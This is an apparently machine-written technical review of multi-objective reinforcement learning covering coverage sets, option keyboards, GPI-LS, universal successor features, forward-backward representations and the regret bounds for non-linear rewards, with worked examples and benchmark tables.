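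These results suggest that the saving is real here, since OKB did better without using more interactions. However, the robot task is a favorable case because every reward, whatever the number of targets, amounts to bringing the block to some point on or above the same table. The tasks therefore have much more in common than eight unrelated objectives would. High average returns also don't bound the regret at the worst weights.

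One Highway run shows why the meta-policy can be easy to learn. During the first ten steps, the meta-policy's output hardly changed, while the base policies kept alternating between steering, accelerating and idling. For most of that run, the meta-policy only had to select whether to favor speed or the right-hand lane.

### What the keyboard adds beyond linear rewards

Since z can change from state to state, the keyboard can also solve some tasks whose reward isn't linear in the features. Alegre and colleagues prove that OKB's base policies suffice if, in every state, an optimal policy for some linear reward would take the task's best action. In each state, the meta-policy then outputs the z it would use for that linear reward.

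They tested this in a grid where the agent had to collect all items of one type before touching the other. The meta-policy, trained specifically for this task, succeeded and learned faster than one that used Alver and Precup's independent policies. A standard deep reinforcement learning agent without stored policies failed. In Alver and Precup's version of the task, a standard agent eventually learned, and the independent policies matched its final performance.

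Some other non-linear tasks still cannot be solved optimally. For instance, no z selects D for the user who preferred it in the five-action example, because D lies inside the polytope. Alegre and colleagues use a similar example to prove that no keyboard can optimally solve some tasks with state-dependent weights, even if it is built on a full coverage set.

Storing more policies can reduce what a keyboard can do. Suppose an agent with one feature can stop and get 0, or continue to a state where it must choose a feature value of +1 or −1. If it stores only the policy that continues and picks +1, then z = −1 makes it stop. If it also stores the policy that picks −1, continuing has a best value of 1 whether z is 1 or −1, so the agent can no longer stop. Stopping isn't optimal for any linear reward except zero, but it is optimal for a task that penalizes both +1 and −1.

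When the reward isn't linear, using the library requires more training, because each task needs its own meta-policy. In *The Laplacian Keyboard*, Chandrasekar and Machado (2026) tested a keyboard that learns its own features from data without rewards. They trained the meta-policy for 200,000 steps on each task with a simulated body and compared its total return over that period with that of an ordinary agent learning from scratch. For Cheetah with one feature, which gives the keyboard only two behaviors to switch between, the total was 0.6 times the ordinary agent's, so a very small library can be slower to use than no library. With ten features, the total was 1.3 times the ordinary agent's. For a four-legged body, where one feature already captured most of what the tasks required, the ratio was 3.3.

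Chandrasekar and Machado also compared their keyboard with OKB in a grid where the agent collects items in a fixed order. OKB received features designed for the task. Their keyboard, which used learned features, came close to OKB's performance, and the gap narrowed with training.

### Storing only the first move

With Yang's first-action menus, the agent does nearly all the work after it sees the weights w. It has a graph of all possible moves, but before seeing w it commits only to a set of first moves.

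In one example, a dispatch terminal has four departure bays, and the weights can have either sign. Each bay leads to a few routes with different totals of two features:

| Bay | Totals of the possible routes |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 2), (2, 2) |
| 3 | (0, 0), (0, 2) |
| 4 | (2, 0), (2, 2) |

The four vertices are the corners of a square, so a coverage set needs four routes. A menu needs only two bays, either 1 and 2 or 3 and 4, because each pair reaches all four corners.

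A coverage set can be exponentially larger than a lossless menu. Suppose one first move enters a chain of d collect-or-decline stages and the other yields nothing. A coverage set needs 2^d policies, but a menu containing only the move that enters the chain loses nothing under any w. A menu never has to be larger than a coverage set of deterministic policies, since their first moves form a lossless menu.

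A menu achieves this by storing only first moves and no later behavior. When the agent receives w, it works backward through the graph to compute the best continuation from each state. This takes time proportional to the number of moves in the graph. A dispatch terminal can do it quickly, but a robot with no model of its surroundings can't do it. An agent that can plan this quickly doesn't need a library of policies. Because a menu of all first moves is always lossless, a smaller one is useful only when keeping moves open requires reserving resources such as bays and transport corridors.

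They also add a computation beforehand. Finding the smallest lossless menu means choosing the fewest first moves that together reach every vertex, which is a set-cover problem with the vertices given only implicitly by the graph. Yang proves that when the number of features can grow, this problem belongs to a class thought to be harder than NP-complete problems. It is still NP-complete when the number of features is fixed at two or more and each move adds at most one unit of one feature. With a single feature the problem is easy, because two first moves are always enough, one leading to the lowest total and one to the highest.

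The agent could also commit to a menu in every state, which would leave it fewer moves to consider when it plans. If it must be able to plan optimally from any state, Yang shows that each state's menu has to be lossless by itself, so the smallest menus can be found one state at a time. If it only needs to plan optimally from the start, it can sometimes drop more moves. Suppose two opening moves lead to different states, and each state offers a final reward feature of 0 or 1. The agent can drop the 1 from one of those states and still plan optimally from the start, because it can reach a 1 through the other state. But if it is already in the reduced state, it can no longer get the 1.

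## How well do the constructions work with learned policies?

Optimistic linear support and worst-case policy iteration both assume that each training run finds an optimal policy. An agent that learns by trial and error can rarely be sure that it has found one. If its training error has a known bound, the guarantees hold almost unchanged. Otherwise, the search can stop early with far more regret than the agent calculated.

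### When the training error has a known limit

If every training run returns a policy within ε of optimal for its weights, optimistic linear support still returns an ε-coverage set, a result that Alegre and colleagues credit to Roijers's thesis, *Multi-objective decision-theoretic planning*. The proof reuses the corner argument. When the search ends, the agent has trained at every corner weight of the final surface, so the regret at each corner is at most ε. Regret is largest at a corner, so it is at most ε throughout W. Errors from different runs don't accumulate, so a hundred runs that are each off by up to 0.1 still give a regret of at most 0.1.

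When the weights sum to one, the upper bound used to rank the queue is a weighted average of the optimal values at tested weights. If each recorded value may be up to ε too low, the bound may also be up to ε too low. An agent that stops when no possible gain exceeds τ can therefore guarantee a regret of at most τ + ε.

The agent must also estimate each policy's successor features. If its estimates of w·ψ are off by up to η for every w in W, the final regret is at most ε + 2η. One η arises because the agent computes the corners from estimated values, and the other because it may later pick a policy that is best only according to the estimates.

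Worst-case policy iteration has a similar guarantee. If the last policy it trains is within ε of optimal, the set's worst-case value is within ε of the best possible.

### When nobody knows the error

Deep reinforcement learning seldom supplies an ε. The five-action example with non-negative weights shows what can go wrong. Suppose the agent has stored A and C, trains at w = (0.5, 0.5), and finds D, worth 5.5, instead of B, worth 7.

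The next corner weights are where D ties with C and with A, at w₁ = 3/7 and w₁ = 7/13. The true borders of B's region are at 1/3 and 3/4. The agent also records 5.5 as the optimum under equal weights, which makes its upper bounds too low:

| w₁ | Best stored value | Calculated upper bound | True optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/7 | 5.71 | 6.14 | 6.86 |
| 7/13 | 5.38 | 5.85 | 7.08 |

At both corners, the supposed upper bound is below the value that B would earn. An agent with a tolerance of 0.5 would stop here because the largest possible gain it computes is 0.46, but the actual regret at w₁ = 7/13 is 1.69.

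An agent that keeps searching may recover. If the next run finds B, the only harm is some extra training and a useless stored policy. But if training returns D again at 7/13 and finds nothing better at 3/7, the queue is empty and the search ends without B. SFOLS, the version of optimistic linear support that uses successor features, never returns to a weight it has already tested. Worst-case policy iteration is more fragile, since a single failed run ends it.

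### Tests with long training runs

Alegre and colleagues compared SFOLS in 2022 with worst-case policy iteration and with a baseline that trains for random weights. They used three environments:

| Environment | Features | Discount factor | Training steps per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 2 | 0.99 | 100,000 |
| Four Room | 3 | 0.95 | 1,000,000 |
| Reacher | 4 | 0.9 | 200,000 |

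The score was the average return over weight vectors drawn uniformly from those with non-negative entries that sum to one. The Deep Sea Treasure evaluation used 64 test tasks and 30 random seeds. Each method received two scores, one with the set-max policy and one with generalized policy improvement (GPI).

In Deep Sea Treasure, GPI needed only three stored policies to reproduce all ten in the coverage set, which took three iterations (300,000 training steps). The stored set itself didn't contain all ten until the 13th iteration (1.3 million steps). Alegre and colleagues could tell that three policies were enough because the ten optimal values in this environment are known, but the agent had no way to detect this after three iterations.

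Worst-case policy iteration stalled early because, whichever policies the agent has stored, the worst weights are (0, 1), under which only time matters. Treasure is never negative and every step adds a time penalty, so moving weight from treasure to time lowers the value of every policy. The agent therefore trains a policy that goes to the nearest treasure, and the iteration stops with at most two of the ten policies.

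In Four Room, where the agent collects three classes of object, worst-case policy iteration produced the best policy set for the first five iterations. This fits Zahavy and colleagues' own results for small sets. Worst-case policy iteration then stopped improving, while SFOLS continued to improve.

Alver and Precup's independent policies, one for each feature, did poorly in Four Room. Alegre and colleagues suggest that this is because the method was designed for undiscounted reward. The test may have been unfavorable for two other reasons. Each independent policy learns to avoid the other classes of object, but no test task had a negative weight, so avoiding objects never helped. The exit also triggers all three features at once, which breaks the method's assumption that the agent can collect each feature separately.

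In Reacher, a two-jointed robot arm moves its tip towards four targets, and neural networks estimate the successor features. SFOLS reached its final performance after five iterations, and the other methods hadn't matched it after 15. SFOLS always begins with the extreme weights, so its first four policies were each trained on a single target, and it needed only one mixed task after them. The random baseline didn't start this way. A baseline that trained once on each target and then on random weights would have shown how much of the lead came from the choice of corner weights.

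The last experiment tested sets built over 15 iterations on a task that changed every 10,000 steps without warning. GPI over SFOLS's policies always did at least as well as the alternatives. A standard deep Q-network performed poorly because it had to relearn its values after every change. The comparison with the Q-network mostly shows the benefit of training beforehand, since 15 iterations in Reacher take three million training steps.

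### What average return leaves out

These experiments are evidence that SFOLS raises average return when there are two to four features. They provide less evidence about coverage, which depends on the weights where the policy set does worst.

In the five-action example, the set {B, C} averages 7.67 over uniformly drawn weights, which is 97% of the optimum of 7.92 that the full coverage set achieves. Under the weights (1, 0), however, {B, C} loses 2 out of 10.

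The gap between average and worst case can widen as features are added, because uniformly drawn weightings land near the extremes less often. With d features, the chance that some feature gets at least 90% of the weight is d × 0.1^(d−1), which is 20% for two features but 0.4% for four. A test on 64 random weightings of four features has about a 77% chance of including no such case. With nine features, only 3.5% of draws give any feature at least half of the weight.

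The tests also used only non-negative weights, which make up an eighth of all directions with three features and a sixteenth with four. So the experiments don't test whether an agent in Four Room can avoid objects when the weights are negative.

Many papers also report hypervolume, the volume of the region between a fixed reference point and the policies' feature totals, counting overlaps once. Alegre and colleagues warn that a diverse set of poor policies can have a high hypervolume. In Reacher, worst-case policy iteration had a higher hypervolume than SFOLS for the first six iterations.

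Hypervolume can even rank an incomplete set above a coverage set. With the reference point (0, 0), policy B covers a rectangle of 8 × 6 = 48. A and C each have a total of 0 on one feature, so they add no area, and the coverage set {A, B, C} scores 48. The set {B, D} scores 52 because D adds area, although a coverage set never needs D and {B, D} has a regret of 3 when only the second feature matters. Moving the reference point to (−1, −1) reverses the order, to 69 for the coverage set and 68 for {B, D}.

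The largest regret over all weights, which the multi-objective literature calls maximum utility loss, is the measure that matches the definition of coverage. Researchers can compute it only where they already know the optimal values. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* lists five continuous-control benchmarks in which simulated bodies swim, walk or hop. All five have two or three objectives and an unknown Pareto front.

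### Shorter training runs

With a smaller training budget, SFOLS can fail even in Deep Sea Treasure. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* gave each method 4,000 steps per iteration, a 25th of the 2022 budget, though each real step came with five simulated ones. As in the example with D, SFOLS kept storing suboptimal policies, chose the wrong weights based on them, and converged to an incomplete set.

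The same paper's alternative, GPI-LS, ranks corner weights by a gain the agent is guaranteed to achieve. At each corner it subtracts the value of the best stored policy from the value of GPI, and it trains where the difference is largest. This difference is a lower bound on the stored set's regret, even when earlier training runs have failed. With A, C and D stored, GPI would pick B at w₁ = 7/13. The guaranteed gain is therefore 1.69, which is the full regret, whereas SFOLS calculated a possible gain of 0.46.

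GPI-LS also starts each training run from the best stored policy and deletes policies that are no longer best for any weights. It can train on the same weights again until that training meets its stopping criterion. In Deep Sea Treasure, it quickly brought the largest regret close to zero.

A gain of zero doesn't prove that the set is complete. In the key-and-chest example, GPI earned 0, the same as the stored policy, although the optimum was 2. GPI-LS therefore still has to train at every corner. An agent with learned policies can prove that its set is incomplete, but it needs a limit on its training error to prove that the set is complete.

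The paper proves that a stricter comparison can determine whether a single policy is optimal. A stored policy is optimal for w exactly when GPI can't improve its value for any state and first action. In the key example, the comparison has to include buying the key, which is worth 2 if the agent then follows GPI and −1 if it follows the stored policy. Checking every state is practical only in small environments, but the comparison can also direct training. A second algorithm, GPI-PD, learns a model of the environment and generates more simulated experience where the apparent improvement is largest. It learned faster than GPI-LS in Deep Sea Treasure.

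In Minecart, which has three features and continuous states, both algorithms again brought the largest regret close to zero. SFOLS and Envelope, a method that trains one network on randomly drawn weights, did worse with the same network design. In the third test, MO-Hopper, a one-legged robot trades speed against jumping height. GPI-LS and GPI-PD had a higher average return than PG-MORL, an evolutionary method, even though each of its six agents could interact with the environment ten times as much. The paper doesn't report the largest regret for MO-Hopper because the optimal policies are unknown.

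### More features and other teams' tests

In *C-MORL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran GPI-LS on ten benchmarks with up to nine objectives. Their own method, also called C-MORL, trains a few policies for fixed weights. It then looks for gaps between them and fills each gap by improving one objective while keeping the others above a threshold. When the agent receives w, it runs the set-max policy.

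The table gives average returns for some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Objectives | GPI-LS | C-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MO-Ant-2d | 2 | 428 | 429 |
| MO-Humanoid-2d | 2 | 367 | 478 |
| MO-Ant-3d | 3 | 241 | 257 |
| Building-3d | 3 | 7,400 | 10,200 |
| MO-Lunar-Lander | 4 | 18.1 | 23.5 |
| Fruit-Tree | 6 | 6.15 | 6.53 |
| Building-9d | 9 | over 100 hours | 3,500 |

GPI-LS came first only in Minecart, with 0.229 against 0.212, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. Its guarantee depends on how well the policies are trained, and every method had a fixed number of steps, so these results don't contradict it.

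In Building-9d, a task of heating a building, GPI-LS exceeded the 100-hour limit. Liu and colleagues don't identify the cause, which may be the number of corner weights. But PG-MORL and another method, MORL/D, also ran out of time, so the problem isn't limited to linear support.

On MO-Ant-3d, GPI-LS's ranking depended heavily on the measure. It had the lowest hypervolume of the six methods but the second-highest average return. Liu and colleagues explain that its policies covered only part of the Pareto front. None of the reported measures is the largest regret, so they can't show whether those policies were enough for most linear rewards or left high regret at a few weights.

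GPI-LS remains in use. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) kept GPI-LS's method of choosing weights but replaced its learning algorithm. In a truck-driving simulation, 750,000 training steps took about 30 hours instead of 35, and returns over 50 sampled weights improved. The paper reports one average using the best policy in the set for each weighting, and another using the policy the network produces for that weighting. If the second is lower, the agent has learned good policies but doesn't always run the right one. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses GPI-LS as a baseline, with five seeds per method.

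Direct comparisons of ways to build a policy set are still rare. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) attributes this partly to a lack of standard software, which newer shared libraries now provide. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024) publishes data from training runs of optimistic linear support, GPI-LS and other methods. The data include the largest regret, but only for small environments such as Deep Sea Treasure and Fruit-Tree. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a harder problem, in which both the environment and the weights change, and finds that current algorithms generalize poorly.

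Faster simulation could help with the missing measurements. *MO-Playground* (2026) runs multi-objective robot tasks in parallel on graphics processors, whereas earlier toolkits relied on slower CPU simulation. If training becomes fast enough, researchers could train a separate policy for each of many weightings and compare a stored set with them. The comparison would give a lower bound on the set's largest regret even where the optimum is unknown.

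## Can one network replace the list, and what if the reward is not linear?

A coverage set stores each policy separately, even when two policies differ in only one state. An agent can instead train one neural network that takes the reward weights as an extra input and selects actions for whatever weights it is given. The network's size doesn't depend on the number of policies it represents, but it may represent some of them poorly. Some of these methods also learn the features, so a designer doesn't have to list the quantities that rewards may depend on.

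### Universal successor features

*Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) labels each policy with the weights z for which it is optimal. It trains a network ψ(s,a,z) to output the successor features of taking action a in state s and then following policy z. In each state, policy z takes the action with the highest z·ψ(s,a,z). When the agent takes action a in s, observes features φ and moves to s', ψ(s,a,z) should equal φ + γψ(s',a',z) on average, where a' is the action policy z takes in s'. Training reduces the difference. The agent can reuse each observed step to train the network for any number of z.

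When the agent receives w, it sets z = w and takes the action with the highest w·ψ(s,a,w). It can also apply generalized policy improvement (GPI) to several values of z, as if each were a stored policy.

If the network is exact, the agent has zero regret for every w. Otherwise, the regret is at most 2η/(1 − γ), where η is the largest error in w·ψ(s,a,w) over all states and actions. Unlike the earlier bound for stored policies, this one does not include the distance between weights, because the agent queries the network at w itself.

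The factor 1/(1 − γ) remains because the agent can repeat a mistake at every step. Suppose there is one state, the agent can earn 1 or 0 at each step, and γ = 0.9. Always choosing 1 earns a discounted total of 10, and choosing 0 once before switching to 1 earns 9. If the network underestimates the 10 and overestimates the 9, each by slightly more than 0.5, the agent chooses 0 forever and earns 0 instead of 10. Borsa and colleagues and Di Ventura and colleagues both state the bound without this factor on the network's error, but the example shows that the bound needs it.

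A small example in the paper shows how a network can improve on a short list of policies. A traveler can go straight to the best café, with features (1, 0), or to the best restaurant, with features (0, 1). The traveler can also explore, for a small penalty, and reach five more places that serve both. An agent that stores only the policies for (1, 0) and (0, 1) never explores under GPI, because both policies would still go to the café or the restaurant after exploring. With weights (0.71, 0.71) it earns 0.71, although one of the other places is worth 1 before the penalty. A network that also trained on random z between the two tasks came close to the optimum.

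The results were less clear in a simulated 3D room with four types of object. Each training task rewarded one type, and the network trained on values of z close to those tasks. On new tasks, GPI over the four training policies did better than querying the network at the new w. Adding the network's policy for w to those four sometimes made the results worse, especially when some weights were negative. Training on a wider range of z made the single query perform almost as well as GPI.

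### Forward-backward representations

Universal successor features still need someone to supply φ. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, replace φ and ψ with two trained networks. The forward network F(s,a,z) and the backward network B(s,a) each output d numbers. In state s, policy z takes the action a with the highest F(s,a,z)·z. Training makes F(s,a,z)·B(s',a') approximate the expected discounted time the agent spends in (s',a') after taking a in s and then following policy z, divided by how common (s',a') is in the training data.

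Once the agent has a reward r, it sets z to the average of r(s,a)B(s,a) over the training data and follows policy z. The policy's value is the time it spends in each state-action pair multiplied by the reward there, summed over all pairs. Replacing the time with F·B turns this sum into F(s,a,z)·z, which is therefore the policy's own action value. Policy z by definition takes the action with the highest value, so it satisfies Bellman's condition for optimality.

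The argument doesn't require the reward to be linear in given features, but it does require F and B to be exact. Touati and Ollivier prove that exact networks exist if d is at least the number of state-action pairs. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove that a smaller d is never enough. This is because, for any policy, the table of discounted time spent in each state-action pair from each starting pair has full rank, while F·B has rank at most d.

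If d is smaller, there is always some nonzero reward for which the average of r(s,a)B(s,a) is zero. Then z = 0 and every predicted value is zero, so scaling up the reward makes the error as large as we like.

A small d can be enough for a narrow set of tasks. Touati and Ollivier describe a ring of states in which the agent can step either way or stay. Suppose the ring has 12 states, arranged like the hours on a clock. Let B be the two coordinates of a state on the clock face, and F the coordinates of the state that an action leads to. F·B is highest for the action that brings the agent closest to the target. Two dimensions are therefore enough to reach any single state, while covering every reward takes 36. But if the reward is 1 at three o'clock and nine o'clock, the two positions cancel, so z is zero and no action scores higher than another.

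If B is fixed and training makes F as accurate as possible, the resulting policy is optimal for the linear combination of B's outputs that best fits the reward by least squares. The forward-backward method therefore covers a linear reward family whose d features the agent has learned.

Touati and Ollivier also bound the effect of errors in both networks. If the predicted times are off by at most ε in total from every starting pair, the regret is at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest absolute reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound guarantees a regret of at most 2 only if ε is at most 0.0067, out of a total discounted time of 100.

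Training may not reach such accuracy even in tiny environments, because F determines the policy, which determines what F should predict. Zheng and colleagues show that the standard convergence proof doesn't apply to this loop. In an environment with three states and three actions, F·B was still off by about 0.04 after 100,000 training steps.

### Searching the occupancy polytope

The proto successor measure of Agarwal and colleagues stores the space of possible behaviors without tying each policy to a reward. The flow equations impose one condition per state on the occupancy measure, which has one entry per state-action pair. With S states and A actions, the occupancy polytope therefore lies in a flat space of S(A − 1) dimensions. The agent learns a basis Φ and an offset b for this space, so that every occupancy measure has the form

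ρ = b + c₁Φ₁ + c₂Φ₂ + …

Once it has the reward, it solves a linear program to find the coordinates c that give the highest total reward while keeping every entry of ρ non-negative. In the earlier two-state example, the coordinates are the shares of time x and y, and the constraints are the sides of the triangle.

The linear program can handle a large number of vertices because it works with the polytope's sides. A 20-dimensional cube has 1,048,576 vertices but only 40 sides. The agent avoids listing the vertices by waiting to optimize until it has the reward.

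The result is optimal if the basis is complete and the agent enforces every constraint exactly. In practice, Agarwal and colleagues fit a limited basis to randomly generated policies and replace the constraints with penalties. An incomplete basis restricts the search to a slice of the polytope. If the agent in the two-state example keeps only the coordinate x and fixes y at 0, it can represent the policy that stays in state 0 and the policy that switches at every step, but not the one that moves to state 1 and stays there. Under a reward of 1 for each stay in state 1, it earns 0 instead of 9.

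Agarwal and colleagues tested 128-dimensional representations on simulated bodies. Their method's average return on four Walker tasks was 689, compared with 595 for the forward-backward method. On four Cheetah tasks, the averages were 626 and 586. In these tests, they used the basis to learn state features instead of solving the linear program above. They say it is unclear how large the representation should be.

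| Method | Stored | Computed from the reward | Zero regret requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| List with GPI | ψ for each policy | w | A linear reward and, in general, a coverage set |
| Universal successor features | One network ψ(s,a,z) | w | A linear reward and an exact network |
| Forward-backward | F and B | Average of r × B | Exact networks, with d at least states × actions |
| Proto successor measure | Φ and b | Solution of a linear program | A complete basis and exact constraints |

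According to the survey by Di Ventura and colleagues, universal successor features and forward-backward representations extract a policy instantly, while GPI and the proto successor measure have to search for one. The survey argues that instant extraction can guarantee an optimal policy only if training has already matched each policy to a reward for which it is optimal. It also covers "direct" methods, which encode the reward as a short vector and learn the optimal action values for each encoding. The agent treats two rewards with the same encoding as the same task.

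### Has the exponential count gone?

A network doesn't need a separate component for each policy. In Yang's chain of 20 collect-or-decline stages, it only has to check the signs of 20 weights.

A network of moderate size can handle any finite environment with few states, however many vertices the feature polytope has. Value iteration, a standard planning method, starts with all values at zero. In each round, it sets each action's value to that action's reward plus γ times the expected value of the best next action. Ordinary network layers can compute these sums and maxima, and w affects only the rewards. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, 73 rounds are enough for a regret of at most 0.1 under every w.

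But such a network plans from scratch for each w and must contain the transition probabilities for the whole environment. In large environments, the agent must instead train a much smaller network on a sample of weights, with no guarantee that it will be accurate for weights outside the sample.

The target is also hard to fit because successor features jump wherever the optimal policy changes. Suppose the agent makes one forced move before it chooses among the five actions in the running example. For non-negative weights that sum to one, the successor features of that move, ignoring discounting, are (0, 10) when w₁ is just below 1/3 and (8, 6) when it is just above. A network with continuous outputs has to smooth out this jump. Smoothing one border does little harm because B and C have nearly equal values there, differing by only 0.12 when w₁ is 0.01 away from 1/3. With many narrow cones,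 however, the smoothed regions can cover entire cones, and the errors can add up over several decisions.

When the coverage set is large, a single network that replaces it can therefore have approximation error. This error is harder to check for than a policy missing from the list. Optimistic linear support can prove that a list is complete if its solver is exact, whereas bounding a network's regret requires knowing its largest error over all states, actions and weights.

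### Improving one base policy

Zheng and colleagues avoid the circular training problem by fitting F and B only to the policy that collected the data. For a new reward, the agent takes the action that would be best if it followed this base policy afterwards. In the three-state test, the errors fell below 10⁻⁷. On a simulated four-legged body, the average return was 645, compared with 246 for the original method. On Walker, it was slightly lower than the original method's, at 379 compared with 400.

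This is the same as GPI with a single stored policy, so it doesn't cover every reward and can fail in the key-and-chest example.

*SUAF* (Tang, Miao and colleagues, November 2026) introduces spectral universal advantage features, which also improve on a base policy. The features describe how much better or worse each action is than the base policy's average. The agent computes each action's effect on the immediate reward exactly and compresses the delayed effects into k pairs of features. *SUAF* proves that no other rank-k linear compression of these delayed effects has a lower worst-case error, and it gives conditions under which the new policy beats the base policy. These results don't bound the new policy's regret against the optimal policy.

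### When the reward is not linear

Suppose the true reward r differs from w·φ by at most δ at every step. Over an episode, the difference in any policy's value is at most

δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ).

Let π be optimal for w·φ and π* be optimal for r. Replacing r with w·φ lowers the value of π* by at most δ/(1 − γ). Under w·φ, π does at least as well as π*. Changing the reward back to r lowers the value of π by at most another δ/(1 − γ). The regret of π under the true reward is therefore at most

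2δ/(1 − γ).

Touati and Ollivier prove this bound for their method when B is fixed and F is trained perfectly. If the agent has only an ε-coverage set, the same argument gives a regret of at most ε + 2δ/(1 − γ).

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 2, and the loss can reach it. Suppose the agent has two actions at every step, with rewards of 0.01 and −0.01, and the features are zero for both. Every policy is then optimal for the linear approximation, including the one that always takes the worse action. That policy earns −1, while the best policy earns 1.

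Whether a loss of 2 is serious depends on the task. If the agent can earn up to 1 at every step, the loss is 2% of the highest possible value, which is 100. If the agent earns a single reward of 1 for reaching a goal, the bound is more than it could ever earn. The bound is also loose when the approximation is wrong in only a few places. If the error can occur at most once per episode, the regret is at most 2δ, or 0.02 here.

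An agent usually finds w by least squares, which minimizes the average squared error but may leave a large δ. Suppose the reward is 1 in one of 100 equally common states and 0 in the others, and the only feature is always 1. Least squares gives w = 0.01, with an average squared error of 0.0099. But the error at the rewarding state is 0.99, and all policies are equally good under the fitted reward, so the agent may never go to that state. The option keyboard can solve some tasks with non-linear rewards, but only after more training.

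### How many features?

Adding features can reduce δ, because a larger linear family can fit the reward more closely. But it can't shrink the smallest coverage set. Every old reward is still in the new family, with a weight of zero on the new features, so a coverage set for the new family also covers the old family.

Suppose the reward depends on a position between 0 and 1, and differs between two positions by no more than the distance between them. If we divide the range into d equal blocks, with one feature for each, and set each weight to the reward at the middle of its block, the error is at most 1/(2d). With γ = 0.99, the regret from this error is at most 100/d, which is 20 for five blocks and 2 for fifty. Going from five blocks to fifty also raises the main factor in the earlier bound on the size of an ε-coverage set, for a tolerance of 1%, from 10⁴ to 10⁴⁹. The environment may need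 far fewer policies, but the bound no longer guarantees a set of practical size.

If the agent has to infer the reward from examples, more features also require more data. Touati and Ollivier's bound on the resulting error grows with √(d/N), where d is the number of features and N is the number of observed rewards. All else being equal, an agent with ten times as many features needs ten times as many observations to keep the bound the same.

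Di Ventura and colleagues measured several of these effects in a grid of four rooms with 104 states, using blocks of cells as features. Smaller blocks reduced the error from approximating the reward, eventually to zero. But for a fixed number of stored policies, GPI's loss from missing policies grew with the number of features. Universal successor features and forward-backward representations had larger approximation errors. For the forward-backward method, a higher d also reduced the error from compressing the table of discounted times. All the methods had this trade-off, and their total errors were similar.

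The choice of features therefore matters as well as their number. Touati and Ollivier expect their training to favor features that vary smoothly across the environment and to lose local detail. In their maze, an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its goal, and the loss of detail was much smaller with d = 75. A designer who knows which parts of the state affect the reward can leave the other parts out of the features. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, Touati and Ollivier trained B only on the player's position, so the agent could pursue rewards that depended on position in a non-linear way.

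Tang and colleagues report that Ollivier (2025) links the best features to the spectrum of the "advantage operator", which turns a reward into the advantage of each action over a base policy. Here, "best" means the highest expected performance on later tasks when a strong penalty keeps the agent close to the behavior in its data. Features chosen this way suit small changes to that behavior and may not be the best for covering every reward.
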